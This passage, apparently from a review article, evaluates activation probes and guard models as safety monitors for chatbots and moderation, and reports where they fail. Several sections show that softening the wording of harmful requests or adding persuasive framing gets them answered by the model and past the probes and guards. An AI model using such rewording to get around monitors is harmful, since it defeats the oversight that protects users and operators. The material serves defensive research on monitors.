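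Adding this shift to the hidden states made all eight tested models refuse more often, and subtracting it made them refuse less. Zhang and colleagues measured how far each of 71,583 words moved Qwen3.5-4B along the same direction. Sexual terms, slurs and words for violent crime ranked near the top. Appending the ten highest-scoring words to harmless prompts raised the refusal rate by 37 percentage points compared with appending neutral words.

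In nearly all the refusals, the model treated the added word as part of the request, as a human reader might if a question ended with a slur, so it wasn't reacting purely to surface form. Replacing a word with a synonym is a stricter test because the request stays the same. Replacing one word this way in harmless prompts that a model had refused lowered refusals by 3 to 28 points, depending on the model. Zhang and colleagues did not test moderation probes, but a probe on those last tokens would receive the same shifted hidden states.

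### The same topic with a different purpose

Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, argues that probes trained on broad collections of harmful and harmless requests can detect risky subject matter but can't decide whether a particular request is acceptable. He writes the correct label as

H = h(T, I, C)

where T is the text, I the person's intent and C the context, including their role and authorisation. Analysing a malicious program during an authorised investigation and adapting it for an attack can involve the same vocabulary. Some of what separates them may not appear in the text at all, and no classifier that works from the text alone could recover it. Schwarz tests a narrower claim, that probes handle the distinction badly even when the request states it.

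He assembled 450 pairs of requests. Each pair has one harmful and one legitimate request on the same topic, in similar wording. Language models drafted the pairs, and he reviewed and labelled them by hand. His main test uses 70 pairs.

Schwarz did not train the probes on these pairs. For each of five models, he represented each text as a vector by taking the maximum of every hidden-state coordinate over its tokens. He then subtracted the average vector for 100 Alpaca instructions from the average for 100 harmful AdvBench requests. A text's score is its position along the resulting direction. He set the threshold to catch about 95% of a separate set of AdvBench requests and left it unchanged. In the table, the broad test compares other AdvBench requests with harmless XSTest prompts.

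| Model | AUROC, broad test | AUROC, matched pairs | Harmful requests caught, of 70 | Legitimate requests blocked, of 70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.998 | 0.701 | 70 | 69 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.996 | 0.751 | 69 | 69 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.999 | 0.812 | 66 | 57 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.997 | 0.818 | 70 | 68 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.999 | 0.860 | 66 | 48 |

The probes detected purpose to some extent, since the harmful request in a pair scored higher 83% to 93% of the time. But a platform needs one threshold for all topics. Suppose the harmful and legitimate requests score 9 and 8 for malware, and 6 and 5 for fraud. Any threshold low enough to catch the harmful fraud request would also block the legitimate malware request. Schwarz chose new thresholds using some of the matched pairs and tested them on the rest. The average of the miss rate and the false-block rate was still 23% to 33%,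 compared with 50% for guessing.

He applies the term "Entanglement Wall" only to probes that meet criteria he set in advance for ranking loss and threshold errors. Three of the five probes met all the criteria, and the other two gave mixed results. Other classifiers trained on the same broad data made the opposite mistake, catching only 20% to 67% of the harmful requests while blocking at most 21% of the legitimate ones.

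These probes flagged at most 1.2% of XSTest's harmless prompts, compared with the 40% to 80% that Wang and colleagues report. A probe that passes XSTest may therefore still flag legitimate requests on dangerous topics. Length may explain part of the contrast, because XSTest prompts are mostly short questions, while the requests in the 70 pairs are 20–38 words long, and taking a maximum over more tokens can shift the scores. Length can't easily explain the poor ranking within the matched set, where both classes are about equally long.

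### Ignoring the rule

A moderation decision also depends on the rule in force. In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) tested whether probes and guard models use that rule. Their main dataset pairs written rules with scenarios in 20 domains, including data protection law and the policies of Reddit and X. A probe built from the difference between average hidden states reached an AUROC of 0.952. It scored 0.955 when they removed the rule and refitted it, and a rule from the wrong domain gave the same result. With the rule but no scenario, the score fell to 0.563.

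The dataset is part of the problem. Its rule-breaking scenarios evidently tend to sound negative, so a detector can succeed without using the rule. In 14 of the 20 domains, the strongest simple baseline was a direction fitted to separate favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones. That direction averaged 0.914 across all 20 domains.

Sadhu and colleagues therefore wrote a second test in which neither the rule nor the scenario reveals the answer on its own. In one example, a bank may apply simplified checks to dormant personal accounts below $1,000 and institutional accounts below $5,000. Using these checks on a personal account holding $2,500 breaks the rule, but using them on an institutional account with the same balance doesn't. A second rule swaps the limits, which reverses both answers. Each of the 200 templates supplies two rules and two scenarios, making four cases, and random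 guessing gets all four right 6.25% of the time.

The existing probes scored between 0.50 and 0.54 AUROC. A small neural network trained on this test, using Qwen3-8B's hidden states, reached only 0.670 and got 11% of the templates fully correct. Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard also scored close to 0.5, but they never receive the rule, so they could not have done better.

Latent Policy Guard is a more informative case because its developers designed it to apply any policy it is given. It scored 0.535. In a related test, it correctly identified the position of the relevant clause at least 91% of the time, but only 7.1% of its "unsafe" verdicts changed when Sadhu and colleagues replaced that clause with one that permitted the conduct.

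An ordinary Llama-3.1-8B model scored 0.507 when it had to answer in one token. When it could reason step by step first, it scored 0.849 and got all four cases right for 74% of the templates in a sample of 40. That run used far more computation, so it shows mainly that the test is solvable. The test involves comparing numbers, which harassment rules seldom require, so it may overstate the weakness in ordinary moderation.

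### Quoted threats and slurs

The following pairs are invented illustrations of the same problem in moderation.

| Threat or abuse | Similar words in another role |
|---|---|
| You won't make it home on Friday. | You won't make it home on Friday, the caller told her, and police are now looking for him. |
| Get off this bus, you [slur]. | A man called me a [slur] and told me to get off the bus. How do I report him? |
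| Write a message that will scare my ex into coming back. | My ex sent a message to scare me into coming back. Help me write to the police. |

A word-based detector gives the slur the same weight in both texts of the second pair. A probe can in principle do better because hidden states reflect context, but each hidden state reflects only the text up to that point. In the first pair, the model therefore computes identical hidden states for the first seven words of both texts. A method that scores each token and keeps the highest score can't lower that score when the text turns out to be a news report. A method that uses the last token or an average at least has access to the later words.

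*NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* tests whether models can tell hateful statements (use) from replies that repeat part of a statement to rebut it (mention). For example, one reply repeats an antisemitic claim about greed and traces it to medieval stereotypes. The Perspective API's toxicity score misclassified 20% of these replies as hate speech and missed 37% of the hateful statements. GPT-4 misclassified 9% of the replies and missed 20% of the hateful statements. The hate speech samples were small, and newer models may well do better.

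Across replies to hate speech and misinformation, GPT-4's false-alarm rate was 15.8% on replies where it had also mistaken mention for use, and 4.5% on the rest. This is consistent with the confusion causing some of the false alarms, although some replies may be harder on both tasks.

How much this affects overall accuracy depends on how often people quote abuse. *Assessing How Hate, Counterspeech, and Toxicity Affect Hate Group Newcomers* (2024) found that removing quotations and replacing slurs barely changed the average toxicity score of counterspeech, which suggests that such mentions were rare in that data. When they are rare, a platform could have good overall accuracy and still regularly remove posts by people reporting abuse. None of the probe experiments above used quoted threats or slurs, so applying their results to these cases is an inference.

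### Guard models and possible remedies

Guard models are also sensitive to wording. Sadhu and colleagues report that WildGuard flagged 75% of OR-Bench's benign but harmful-sounding prompts, far more than Tsatsos' probes did. WildGuard may also catch more of the harmful prompts, so the probes aren't necessarily better overall. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026), Llama Guard 3 flagged between 15% and 94% of the same 647 requests, depending on how bluntly they were worded. A probe's sensitivity to wording is therefore a poor reason to choose a guard model instead.

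Better training pairs are the best-tested remedy. When Schwarz trained ordinary classifiers on matched pairs, using three of his models, AUROC on held-out pairs rose to between 0.980 and 0.995. The hidden states therefore contained the information, but the probes had not learned to use it from the broad training data. The classifiers also scored 0.930 to 0.982 on two other sets of his pairs. However, a word-frequency classifier trained on the pairs reached 0.955, so the harmful and legitimate requests still differed in wording. An automated judge found that the two requests had the same form in only 72% of its assessments.

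Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, tested the remedy on prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that an AI agent reads. They added two kinds of harmless example to the training data: the same moment in a conversation without the injection, and harmless text in the attack's formatting. Across six models, the median false-alarm rate fell from 80% to 17% on the first kind and from 98% to 11% on the second.

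Each addition mainly reduced the type of false alarm it targeted. Adding only the formatted text cut false alarms on such text from 96% to 12%, but false alarms on injection-free conversations fell only from 57% to 37%. By analogy, a moderation team would probably need news reports, quoted slurs and fiction among its harmless examples, since one kind may not cover the others. The added data also reduced the share of unformatted attacks that the probes caught at the default threshold, from 95% to 58% in applications absent from training.

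Broader training data may help even without matched pairs. Schwarz trained another set of probes on about 3,000 requests in 24 harmful and 19 harmless categories, correcting for how the hidden states vary, much as MLPM does. With thresholds fixed in advance, these probes caught 87% to 97% of the harmful requests in his main test and blocked 13% to 26% of the legitimate ones. On his other three test sets, they blocked fewer legitimate requests but caught only 56% to 91% of the harmful ones. He also changed the pooling and the prompt format, so the broader data may not account for all of the improvement.

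Wang and colleagues found that probing a different layer helped little. After training on BeaverTailsEval, their probes on the first, middle and last layers detected between 23% and 46% of AdvBench requests. They tested each layer separately, so their results do not show whether combining layers, as SIREN does, would help.

It is also unclear whether probes do better when they read more tokens. Schwarz trained a recurrent network, which processes tokens in order, on his matched pairs. It scored 0.954 to 0.969, slightly below the simpler classifiers that used only the last token of the request. He did not test a probe that learns which tokens to weight. Meyoyan and Del Corro found that their self-attention probe lost less accuracy than simple pooling when they changed the training dataset, but they did not test it on pairs that share a topic and differ in purpose.

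## Do probes add anything to refusals and plain text classifiers?

A chatbot already refuses many harmful requests, and a small text classifier can flag others without using the chatbot's hidden states. Suppose a probe on those hidden states catches 80 of 100 harmful requests, and the chatbot would have refused 75 of those 80 anyway. The probe's recall is 80%, but it prevents at most five harmful replies, and it adds nothing if a text classifier would also have caught those five.

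Two studies from autumn 2026 measure what probes add to refusals and text classifiers for requests to chatbots. Only the comparisons with text classifiers apply directly to social media posts. A post doesn't ask a chatbot for anything, so there is no refusal to compare with.

### Harm and refusal at two positions

The case for probes assumes that a model can recognise a harmful request and still answer it. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, looked for signs of this at two positions: the last token of the user's request and, a few tokens later, the end of the fixed markers that a chat template adds before the reply. The model has processed the whole request at both positions, but it starts its reply only at the second.

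In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao and colleagues examined harmful requests that the model answered. At the request's last token, the hidden states for these requests were closer to those for refused harmful requests than to those for harmless ones, but at the last template token they resembled those for accepted requests. The researchers also appended a question to harmless requests, asking whether they could cause harm. Shifting the hidden states along the direction that separates harmful from harmless requests changed the model's answer from "No" to "Certainly", while shifting them along the refusal direction generally left it at "No". In an online explanation of the paper, they add that the harmfulness direction may vary between kinds of risk, while refusal directions are more consistent. If so, the request's last token is probably the better place to tell harassment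 from violence.

They built a detector, Latent Guard, on the hidden states at the request's last token. Its score is

s = average over layers l of [cos(h_l, μ_l⁺) − cos(h_l, μ_l⁻)]

where h_l is the hidden state after layer l, μ_l⁺ is the average for about 100 harmful requests that the model refused, and μ_l⁻ is the average for 100 harmless requests that it answered. A score of zero or more counts as harmful. On Qwen2, Latent Guard correctly classified 75% of harmful prompts that used persuasion, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3. All the prompts in that test were harmful, however, so it couldn't reveal false alarms.

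### A judgment of the request or a plan to refuse

Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, tested this idea on 15 open chat models with up to 32 billion parameters. (Their study is separate from Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues' comparison of prompts and replies.) By varying the position, the formula and the training data, they produced 38 classifiers based on hidden states, which they call readers. They treat a reader's score for a request x as a mixture:

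s(x) = a J(x) + b P(x) + ε

J is a judgment of how harmful the request is, P is the model's tendency to refuse it, and ε is noise. If the score depends mostly on P, the probe is a poor check on the model. Any framing that stops the model from refusing will also lower the score, and a harmless request that the model wrongly refuses will get a high score.

They can't work out a and b from the scores, because J and P both depend on the same request. Instead, they use prompts on which two models, A and B, disagree, with one refusing and the other answering. Let π_AB be the chance that A's score is higher for a prompt that A refused than for one that A answered, and let π_BA be the same for B. Their statistic is

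Π = π_AB + π_BA − 1

If the two models' readers both gave each prompt the same score, that score would agree with A's refusals exactly as much as it disagreed with B's, and Π would be 0. If each score follows its own model's decisions, so that both chances are, for example, 0.7, Π is 0.4.

On 1,048 prompts, Latent Guard's median Π was 0.04 at the request's last token and 0.23 at the last template token, compared with 0.45 for the model's own probability of opening with a refusal. The request's last token therefore mostly carries a judgment that different models share, while the last template token carries each model's own plan. This supports Zhao and colleagues' main claim, although the test can't detect a plan to refuse that all the models share.

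Part of the original evidence is weaker than it looked. Zhao and colleagues sorted some requests by how the model behaved without the template tokens. Removing those tokens makes the model refuse far less often, but Mishra and colleagues repeated this on 18 models and found that most of the drop in refusals came from incoherent replies. For Llama-3-8B, the number of harmful requests counted as accepted rose from 39 to 226, but the share of those that the model actually complied with fell from 88% to 10%.

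### Comparison at equal false alarms

A classifier can catch more harmful requests than the model refuses just by having a low threshold, so a fair comparison has to hold false alarms equal. For each model, Mishra and colleagues counted the harmless prompts it refused and set every classifier's threshold to flag exactly the same number of harmless prompts. Then they compared the shares of harmful prompts caught.

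The test set contains 2,248 reworded requests, 1,712 of them harmful. Some of the harmful ones use slang, misspellings or a different sentence form, and others add an argument that the request is legitimate or wrap it in a jailbreak. The 536 harmless prompts are either ordinary requests wrapped in the same kind of jailbreak or everyday instructions with one or two words changed to sound violent or criminal. The median model refused 32.1% of the harmful prompts and 4.5% of the harmless ones (about 24).

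The table gives medians over the 15 models. The activation readers use the request's last token, and every classifier except Llama Guard 3 was trained on the same 2,000 examples per class.

| Method | AUROC | Harmful prompts caught |
|---|---|---|
| Latent Guard | 0.65 | 24.1% |
| Linear probe | 0.809 | 31.5% |
| Small neural network on hidden states | 0.809 | 36.0% |
| Word frequencies (TF-IDF) | 0.75 | 23.9% |
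| Sentence embeddings, logistic regression | 0.794 | 32.7% |
| Sentence embeddings, small neural network | 0.811 | 34.9% |
| Llama Guard 3, as released | 0.811 | 39.5% |
| The model's own refusal | – | 32.1% |

A sentence embedding is a single vector that summarises a text, and a separate public model produced the ones used here. The linear probe caught about as many harmful prompts as the classifier on these embeddings, and about as many as the model refused. The probe's AUROC was higher than the classifier's by a median of 0.015, but the difference was clear in only three models, and in one the embeddings were clearly better. With 500 examples per class, the embeddings scored 0.80 and the best reader scored 0.77.

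Probes beat classifiers based on word counts. The linear probe's AUROC was 0.060 higher than TF-IDF's, with a clear lead in 14 of the 15 models. Tsatsos found a larger gap on XSTest, where his probes scored 0.878 to 0.931 and the best word-based classifier scored 0.728. On OR-Bench, the same probes scored only 0.669 to 0.840, and the same word-based classifier scored 0.640. Tsatsos didn't test sentence embeddings, which closed most of the gap between word counts and the probe in Mishra and colleagues' tests.

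Testing only on held-out prompts from the training sources would not have revealed any of this. On those prompts, every reader had an AUROC of at least 0.998, the embedding classifiers had 0.98 to 0.99, and TF-IDF had 0.96 to 0.98.

The linear probe clearly outperformed sentence embeddings only on persuasively framed requests, where its AUROC was 0.11 higher. This gain was clear in all 15 models but required 2,000 examples per class. Latent Guard, which uses simple averages, lost accuracy on these requests however many examples it had. Chatbots need the most help with persuasively framed requests, because the median model refused only about 5% of them. It refused 65% of requests with slang, misspellings and similar changes, which was more than most classifiers that read activations at the request's last token could detect.

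The choice of harmless prompts can reverse the comparison with refusals. When Mishra and colleagues set the threshold using only the harmless instructions with alarming words, the linear probe caught 47 percentage points more harmful prompts than the model refused, while the embedding network caught only 3 points more. But at the same threshold, the probe flagged 59% of the harmless requests in jailbreak wrapping, while the model refused 4% of them. The probe had apparently learned to discount alarming words, because its training data included many harmless requests that sound alarming, but it hadn't learned to discount jailbreak wrapping. The embedding classifiers were trained on the same examples and didn't learn to discount either.

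The same problem explains much of the contrast with Zhao and colleagues' results. When Mishra and colleagues set thresholds using ordinary harmless prompts, the linear probe caught 72% of the persuasively framed requests that the models had answered, close to Zhao and colleagues' 75%, but it also flagged 35% of the harmless reworded prompts. Persuasive framing barely affected how Llama Guard 3 ranked prompts, but it pushed most scores below the default threshold, so the guard flagged only 11% of the framed requests whose plain versions it had caught. At equal false-alarm rates, Llama Guard 3 beat the original Latent Guard in every model, by a median of 17 points.

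*Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition* reports a more favourable result: a hidden-state detector called Sentinel missed half as many harmful prompts as the model's refusals did and outperformed Llama Guard 3. But missing fewer harmful prompts is evidence of added information only if the detector doesn't also raise more false alarms.

### A more sensitive copy of the refusal

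Readers at the last template token did better. When Mishra and colleagues moved the original Latent Guard to this position, it caught a median of 43.9% of the harmful prompts at the same false-alarm rate. Its median gain over refusal was 7.4 points, and it was clearly better than refusal in 12 models and clearly worse in none. On the reworded prompts, however, its Π was 0.42, close to the 0.49 for the model's probability of opening with a refusal.

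The gain over refusal has two parts:

gain = (1 − r) × h_ans − r × (1 − h_ref)

Here r is the share of harmful prompts that the model refused, h_ref is the share of refused prompts that the reader flagged, and h_ans is the share of answered prompts that the reader flagged. With median values of 0.32, 0.94 and 0.18, the reader gains about 12 percentage points from flagging answered prompts and loses about 2 from missing refused ones. Because these are separate medians, the result differs from the median gain. The gain therefore depends on which responses count as answers.

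Mishra and colleagues counted a reply as a refusal if it contained a phrase from a fixed list, so a refusal worded differently counted as an answer. A language model checked 135 of these answers to harmful prompts and classified only 13 as giving harmful help. Many of the others were refusals or partial, sanitised replies. Much of the reader's apparent advantage may therefore come from detecting refusals that the phrase list missed.

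The results with more training data also suggest that the template-token readers don't judge harm. More examples with harm labels should improve a reader that judges harm, but as the training set grew from 100 to 2,000 examples per class, the linear probe went from beating refusal by 8.2 points to trailing it by 2.5. Its Π also fell, from 0.25 to 0.12. Across all 38 readers, those with a Π of at least 0.25 had median gains of 4 to 10 points, and none of the rest gained more than about 3.

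In one of the harmless prompts, the user asks for synonyms of "happy" to "murder" in an essay. Llama-3-8B answered it, and Latent Guard flagged it only at the request's last token, where the word "murder" triggered the flag. Gemma-3-12B refused it, and Latent Guard flagged it only at the last template token, where the flag followed from the model's mistaken refusal.

A template-token reader can still be useful because it can predict a refusal before the chatbot writes anything. It also catches some requests that the model would have answered, since a few of the flagged replies that Mishra and colleagues examined were fully compliant. But it offers little protection when the model fails to refuse. For each of three models that they examined closely, between 366 and 568 of the 750 persuasively framed requests got an answer and passed both versions of Latent Guard as well as Llama Guard 3.

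The text contains more information than any of these methods extracted. Jev, a commercial model that answers yes-or-no questions with a probability, caught 66.8% of the harmful prompts at the same false-alarm rate, using only the text and a written definition of harm. It isn't directly comparable to a probe, because it needs a separate paid call for each prompt and its developer hasn't published its size or training data.

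Mishra and colleagues tested only fairly simple probes on single positions. Probes that combine tokens or layers, such as SIREN and the attention-pooled probes, might perform better.

### Requests that the chatbot answers

Karne's *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* measures how often monitors, including an attention-pooled probe, catch the requests that a chatbot would answer. Karne took 647 harmful requests from three benchmarks and had a language model rewrite each at three levels of explicitness without changing its aim. The indirect version only implies the aim, the direct version states it plainly, and the blunt version uses charged language or spells out the malicious intent.

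He gave each version to Gemma-4-31B eight times and counted it as answered if at least one reply complied. The chatbot answered 12 of the blunt requests, 71 of the direct ones and 340 of the indirect ones. For 344 requests, it refused the blunt version but answered a softer one. Two automated graders agreed for 297 of these that at least one answer was harmful in light of the original request, which suggests that the softer versions were not simply asking for something milder.

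Karne then set each monitor's threshold to flag 1% of 10,000 harmless messages from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. He trained the two probes on 3,000 prompts from WildGuardMix. The middle columns of the table show how many of the indirect requests each monitor caught.

| Monitor | Caught, of 307 the chatbot refused | Caught, of 340 the chatbot answered | Missed, of the 344 that softer wording got answered |
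|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 67% | 21% | 270 |
| Attention-pooled probe | 71% | 22% | 259 |
| Latent Guard | 66% | 24% | 261 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 26% | 4% | 321 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 55% | 26% | 245 |
| WildGuard | 63% | 47% | 177 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 63% | 55% | 153 |

The probes caught more of the refused requests than any guard did, but fewer than half as many of the answered ones as WildGuard. Ordinary recall would have favoured the probes because it also counts catches of refused requests, which changed nothing since the model had already refused. The attention-pooled probe was barely better than the linear one, so combining tokens didn't solve the problem here. The best guard, gpt-oss-safeguard, is a 120-billion-parameter OpenAI model that reasons about a written policy before classifying a request, and it takes far more compute to run than a probe.

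The two probes had AUROCs of 0.91 and 0.92 on the indirect requests because most of these requests still scored higher than ordinary conversation. But they didn't score high enough to pass a threshold that allows 1% false alarms, and it was hard to tell this from AUROC.

Karne attributes the shared failures to how explicitly requests are worded. As the wording softened, the hidden states of both the model and the guards moved away from those of the harmful examples. He also computed the average difference between Qwen3Guard's hidden states for blunt and indirect requests. Of the indirect requests that the model had answered, the guard originally flagged 26%. Adding half of this difference to its hidden states, without changing the text, raised that share to 91%. The corresponding difference between blunt and indirect harmless requests raised it to 70%, so the guard's verdict depends partly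 on bluntness itself.

This fits Mishra and colleagues' results at the request's last token. A judgment independent of a model's refusal can still fail on the same requests if soft wording affects both.

The gap between how often the guards caught refused and answered requests was among the largest for harassment and violence. On indirect requests about violence and weapons, the four guards together caught refused requests 1.84 times as often as answered ones. The ratio was 1.78 for hate and harassment and 1.56 across all categories. Karne gives no such breakdown for the probes.

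The catch rates depend on which harmless messages are used to set the threshold. Every monitor did worse when LMSYS-Chat-1M, another collection of real conversations, replaced WildChat. WildGuard still caught far more requests than the probes did. It missed 258 of the 344, and the attention-pooled probe missed 328.

### Teaching a guard to ignore wording

Karne fine-tuned Qwen3Guard on 450 of the requests and tested it on the other 197. The chatbot had answered 105 of the indirect versions in the test set. He reset the threshold after each round of training so that Qwen3Guard again flagged 1% of WildChat messages.

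| Training data | Answered indirect requests caught | Indirect harmless messages flagged | XSTest harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 24% | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| Harmful requests in their original wording | 42% | 0.2% | 13.7% |
| Harmful requests at three levels | 98% | 16.1% | 11.2% |
| Harmful and harmless requests at three levels | 89% | 1.1% | 9.4% |
| The same, plus harmless requests with harm words and a penalty | 88% | 1.1% | 4.8% |

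When the only indirectly worded requests in the training data were harmful, the guard learned to treat indirectness as a sign of harm. Adding harmless requests at the same three levels removed most of the resulting false alarms. The penalty in the last row limited changes to the guard's original scores for harmless texts. It reduced false alarms on harmless texts with alarming words, but the false-alarm rate on XSTest remained well above the original 0.4%.

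Some of the improvement may be specific to text from the language model that wrote both the training and test versions. Across 24 benchmarks that were not in the training data, average recall rose from 44% to 55% with harmful and harmless requests at three levels, and to 52% with the last recipe. Both gains are much smaller than the one on Karne's own requests.

Adding harmless prompts to the training data without matching their wording to the harmful ones can make a guard worse at catching harmful requests. When Karne trained the guard on the harmful requests in their original wording and 1,350 harmless but harmful-sounding prompts from OR-Bench, it caught only 3.5% of the answered indirect requests. It had apparently learned to treat indirect requests on sensitive subjects as safe. He did not retrain the probes, so it is unknown whether the recipe would work for them.

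### Whether classifiers miss the same requests

A probe weaker than a guard could still be worth adding if the two made different mistakes. A 2024 workshop paper, *Activation Monitoring*, reports that the errors of probes and text classifiers are uncorrelated, and recommends combining them. Karne, however, concludes that monitors miss the same requests and that combining them helps little.

Karne's own figures show less overlap than this conclusion suggests. He tested all 21 pairs of his seven monitors, counting a request as caught if either monitor flagged it, and tightened the thresholds so that each pair flagged at most 1% of harmless messages. If the misses in a pair were unrelated, the number of requests that both missed would be

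344 × (m₁ / 344) × (m₂ / 344)

where m₁ and m₂ are the numbers that each monitor misses alone at the tighter thresholds. Fifteen pairs missed more than this. But among the 12 pairs that combine a guard with a probe or Latent Guard, the difference ranged from 3 fewer than predicted to 19 more. For Qwen3Guard and the linear probe, the prediction was 269 and the actual number was 274. Their errors on these 344 requests were close to independent.

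The choice of data can explain how errors look independent in one test and correlated in another. Across all 647 requests, the attention-pooled probe and WildGuard both missed far more indirect versions than direct ones. Suppose their errors are independent within each kind of wording:

| Wording | Probe misses | WildGuard misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 6% | 12% | 0.7% |
| Indirect | 55% | 46% | 25.3% |
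| Half of each | 30.5% | 29% | 13.0% |

If the two classifiers' errors were independent, both would miss the same 8.8% of requests in the mixed set (30.5% of 29%). They actually both miss 13.0%, because both do badly on the indirect half, and the correlation between their errors is about 0.2. A test of only direct requests would show no correlation. Most of the 344 requests in Karne's test were answered only in their indirect form, and this similarity may be why the errors overlap so little.

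*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) supports this explanation, because controlling for case difficulty removed most of the association between the failures of safeguards other than the guard model. The 2024 result could therefore be correct for a dataset whose cases vary little in difficulty but not hold for live traffic. Differences in classifiers and training data could also contribute to the disagreement.

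A second monitor isn't worth adding if it raises too many false alarms, even if its errors are independent of the first monitor's. With each threshold set separately to allow 1% false alarms, WildGuard and the attention-pooled probe together missed 162 of the 344 requests and flagged 1.7% of harmless messages. WildGuard alone missed 177 requests at its 1% threshold, but only 133 when the threshold was loosened to allow 2% false alarms. A team with both monitors would do better to loosen WildGuard's threshold than to add the probe.

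Averaging the two monitors' scores can work better than flagging a message whenever either monitor does. When Karne averaged each message's rank under Qwen3Guard and the linear probe, the average missed 225 requests at a 1% false-alarm rate, compared with 245 for Qwen3Guard alone and 270 for the probe alone. In *Detecting High Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, averaging a probe's prediction with a language model's on uncertain cases also beat either method alone. So a probe can add some information to a guard of similar strength, but averaging requires running both on the same text. WildGuard alone missed fewer requests than Karne's average of Qwen3Guard and the probe.

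### Posts and comments

The comparison with sentence embeddings matters most for posts. A chatbot already computes hidden states when it processes a request, so a probe that only matches an embedding classifier's accuracy may still be preferable because it adds less computation. A platform that moderates posts would have to run a large language model on every post just to obtain the hidden states. To justify this, a probe would need to be more accurate than an embedding classifier, and Mishra and colleagues found little improvement on requests.

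The probe's gain on persuasive framing may not carry over to posts, because people use that framing to get a chatbot to cooperate. Its ability to discount alarming words is more promising, because posts often contain harmless phrases such as "killing time" or "murdering a song". The probe's extra false alarms appeared on prompts wrapped in jailbreak text, which few posts contain. But the prompts with alarming words in the experiment were instructions to a chatbot, reworded by one language model and checked by another.

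Indirect wording is likely to be a problem for posts too. "It would be a shame if something happened to your dog" is a threat with no violent words. Karne's requests are for help with harm, so they don't show how often a probe or a guard would miss a threat like this.

Tillman and Mossing come closest to testing posts, but they trained classifiers only on GPT-4o's hidden states. Training a logistic regression on sentence embeddings of the same 2,088 passages would show how much of the probes' accuracy on harassment and violence requires a large model's hidden states.

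## Scoring a reply while it is being written

Chatbots usually display a reply as they generate it, so a classifier that waits for the finished text can flag a threat only after the user has read it. A probe can flag it sooner because the model computes new hidden states for each token, which the probe can use to update its score. The application can hold each token back until it has the updated score.

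A separate guard model can also check a reply token by token, but the operator then has to run a second model on the same text. *Qwen3Guard-Stream*, the live version of Qwen3Guard, works this way. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) describes a guard that scores each token while the chatbot generates the next. Scoring a token takes about 22 milliseconds, so it delays the reply only if the chatbot generates tokens faster than that.

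### From token scores to an alarm

In the simplest arrangement, the probe gives each token a score g_t = w · h_t + b, and the application stops the reply as soon as one score reaches a threshold τ. A single mistake can therefore stop a harmless reply. If the probe wrongly flagged one harmless token in 1,000, and its mistakes were independent, it would stop about a third of harmless 400-token replies (1 − 0.999⁴⁰⁰). Real mistakes tend to cluster, which lowers this figure, but the risk still grows with the length of the reply.

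Averaging over recent tokens reduces the problem. *AERIC* (2026) describes a monitor for harmful dialogue that uses an exponential moving average:

m_t = λ g_t + (1 − λ) m_{t−1}, with an alarm when m_t ≥ τ

The weight λ lies between 0 and 1, and a smaller value makes the average change more slowly. AERIC uses 0.3.

Suppose a reply begins "A killer outfit, but your" and continues with insults about the user's body. In this invented example, the probe gives 0.9 to "killer" and to every word from the sixth onwards, and 0.1 to every other word. The threshold is 0.5, and the average starts at 0.1.

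| Word | 1 | 2 ("killer") | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Average, λ = 0.3 | 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.40 | **0.55** | – | – | – | – |
| Average, λ = 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.46 | **0.51** |

Without smoothing, the alarm goes off at "killer". With λ = 0.3 it goes off at the second abusive word, and with λ = 0.1 at the sixth.

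The slower average looks worse here, but it tolerates longer quotations. If the average starts at a and the next k words all score g, it reaches

m = g − (g − a)(1 − λ)^k

With a = 0.1 and g = 0.9, the smoothed score crosses 0.5 after two words when λ is 0.3 and after seven when λ is 0.1. A news summary that quotes a three-word threat would therefore set off the alarm at λ = 0.3 but not at λ = 0.1. No value of λ can both catch a three-word threat and ignore a three-word quotation if the probe scores them the same.

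Other systems use different rules. Qwen3Guard-Stream requires two flagged tokens in a row, which would also raise an alarm at the seventh word in the example. *Kelp* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) and *ADTGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) use small trained networks to adjust the smoothing at every token, so the score can respond quickly to clear evidence and slowly to weak evidence. *NExT-Guard* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies a threshold to each token's score without smoothing.

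A system can also check less often. *PGuard* (2026) describes scoring every tenth token, so a token waits at most nine steps for the next check. *SentGuard* (2026) describes a guard that checks after each sentence, so a quoted threat can be attributed to someone before the guard scores it. Its early stops still saved an average of 64 to 451 tokens on unsafe replies, depending on the benchmark.

### Finding where the harm begins

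Most datasets label a whole reply as harmful without marking where the harm begins. If a threat follows 60 harmless tokens and the builder copies the label to every token, the probe is trained to score those 60 tokens as harmful. Training on the last token alone avoids this, but leaves the scores on earlier tokens unconstrained. Li and colleagues tested a version of Kelp trained that way on replies to prompts from WildGuard. Its F1 was 84.3 when only the last token counted, but 50.9 when any token could trigger an alarm.

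The five systems deal with the missing labels in different ways:

| System | Hidden states it reads | Labels it needs | How it locates the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Stream | Its own | Whole replies | Tests where each partial reply leads |
| Kelp | The chatbot's | Whole replies | Assumes a harmless opening |
| ADTGuard | The chatbot's | Whole replies | Uses rises in its own earlier scores |
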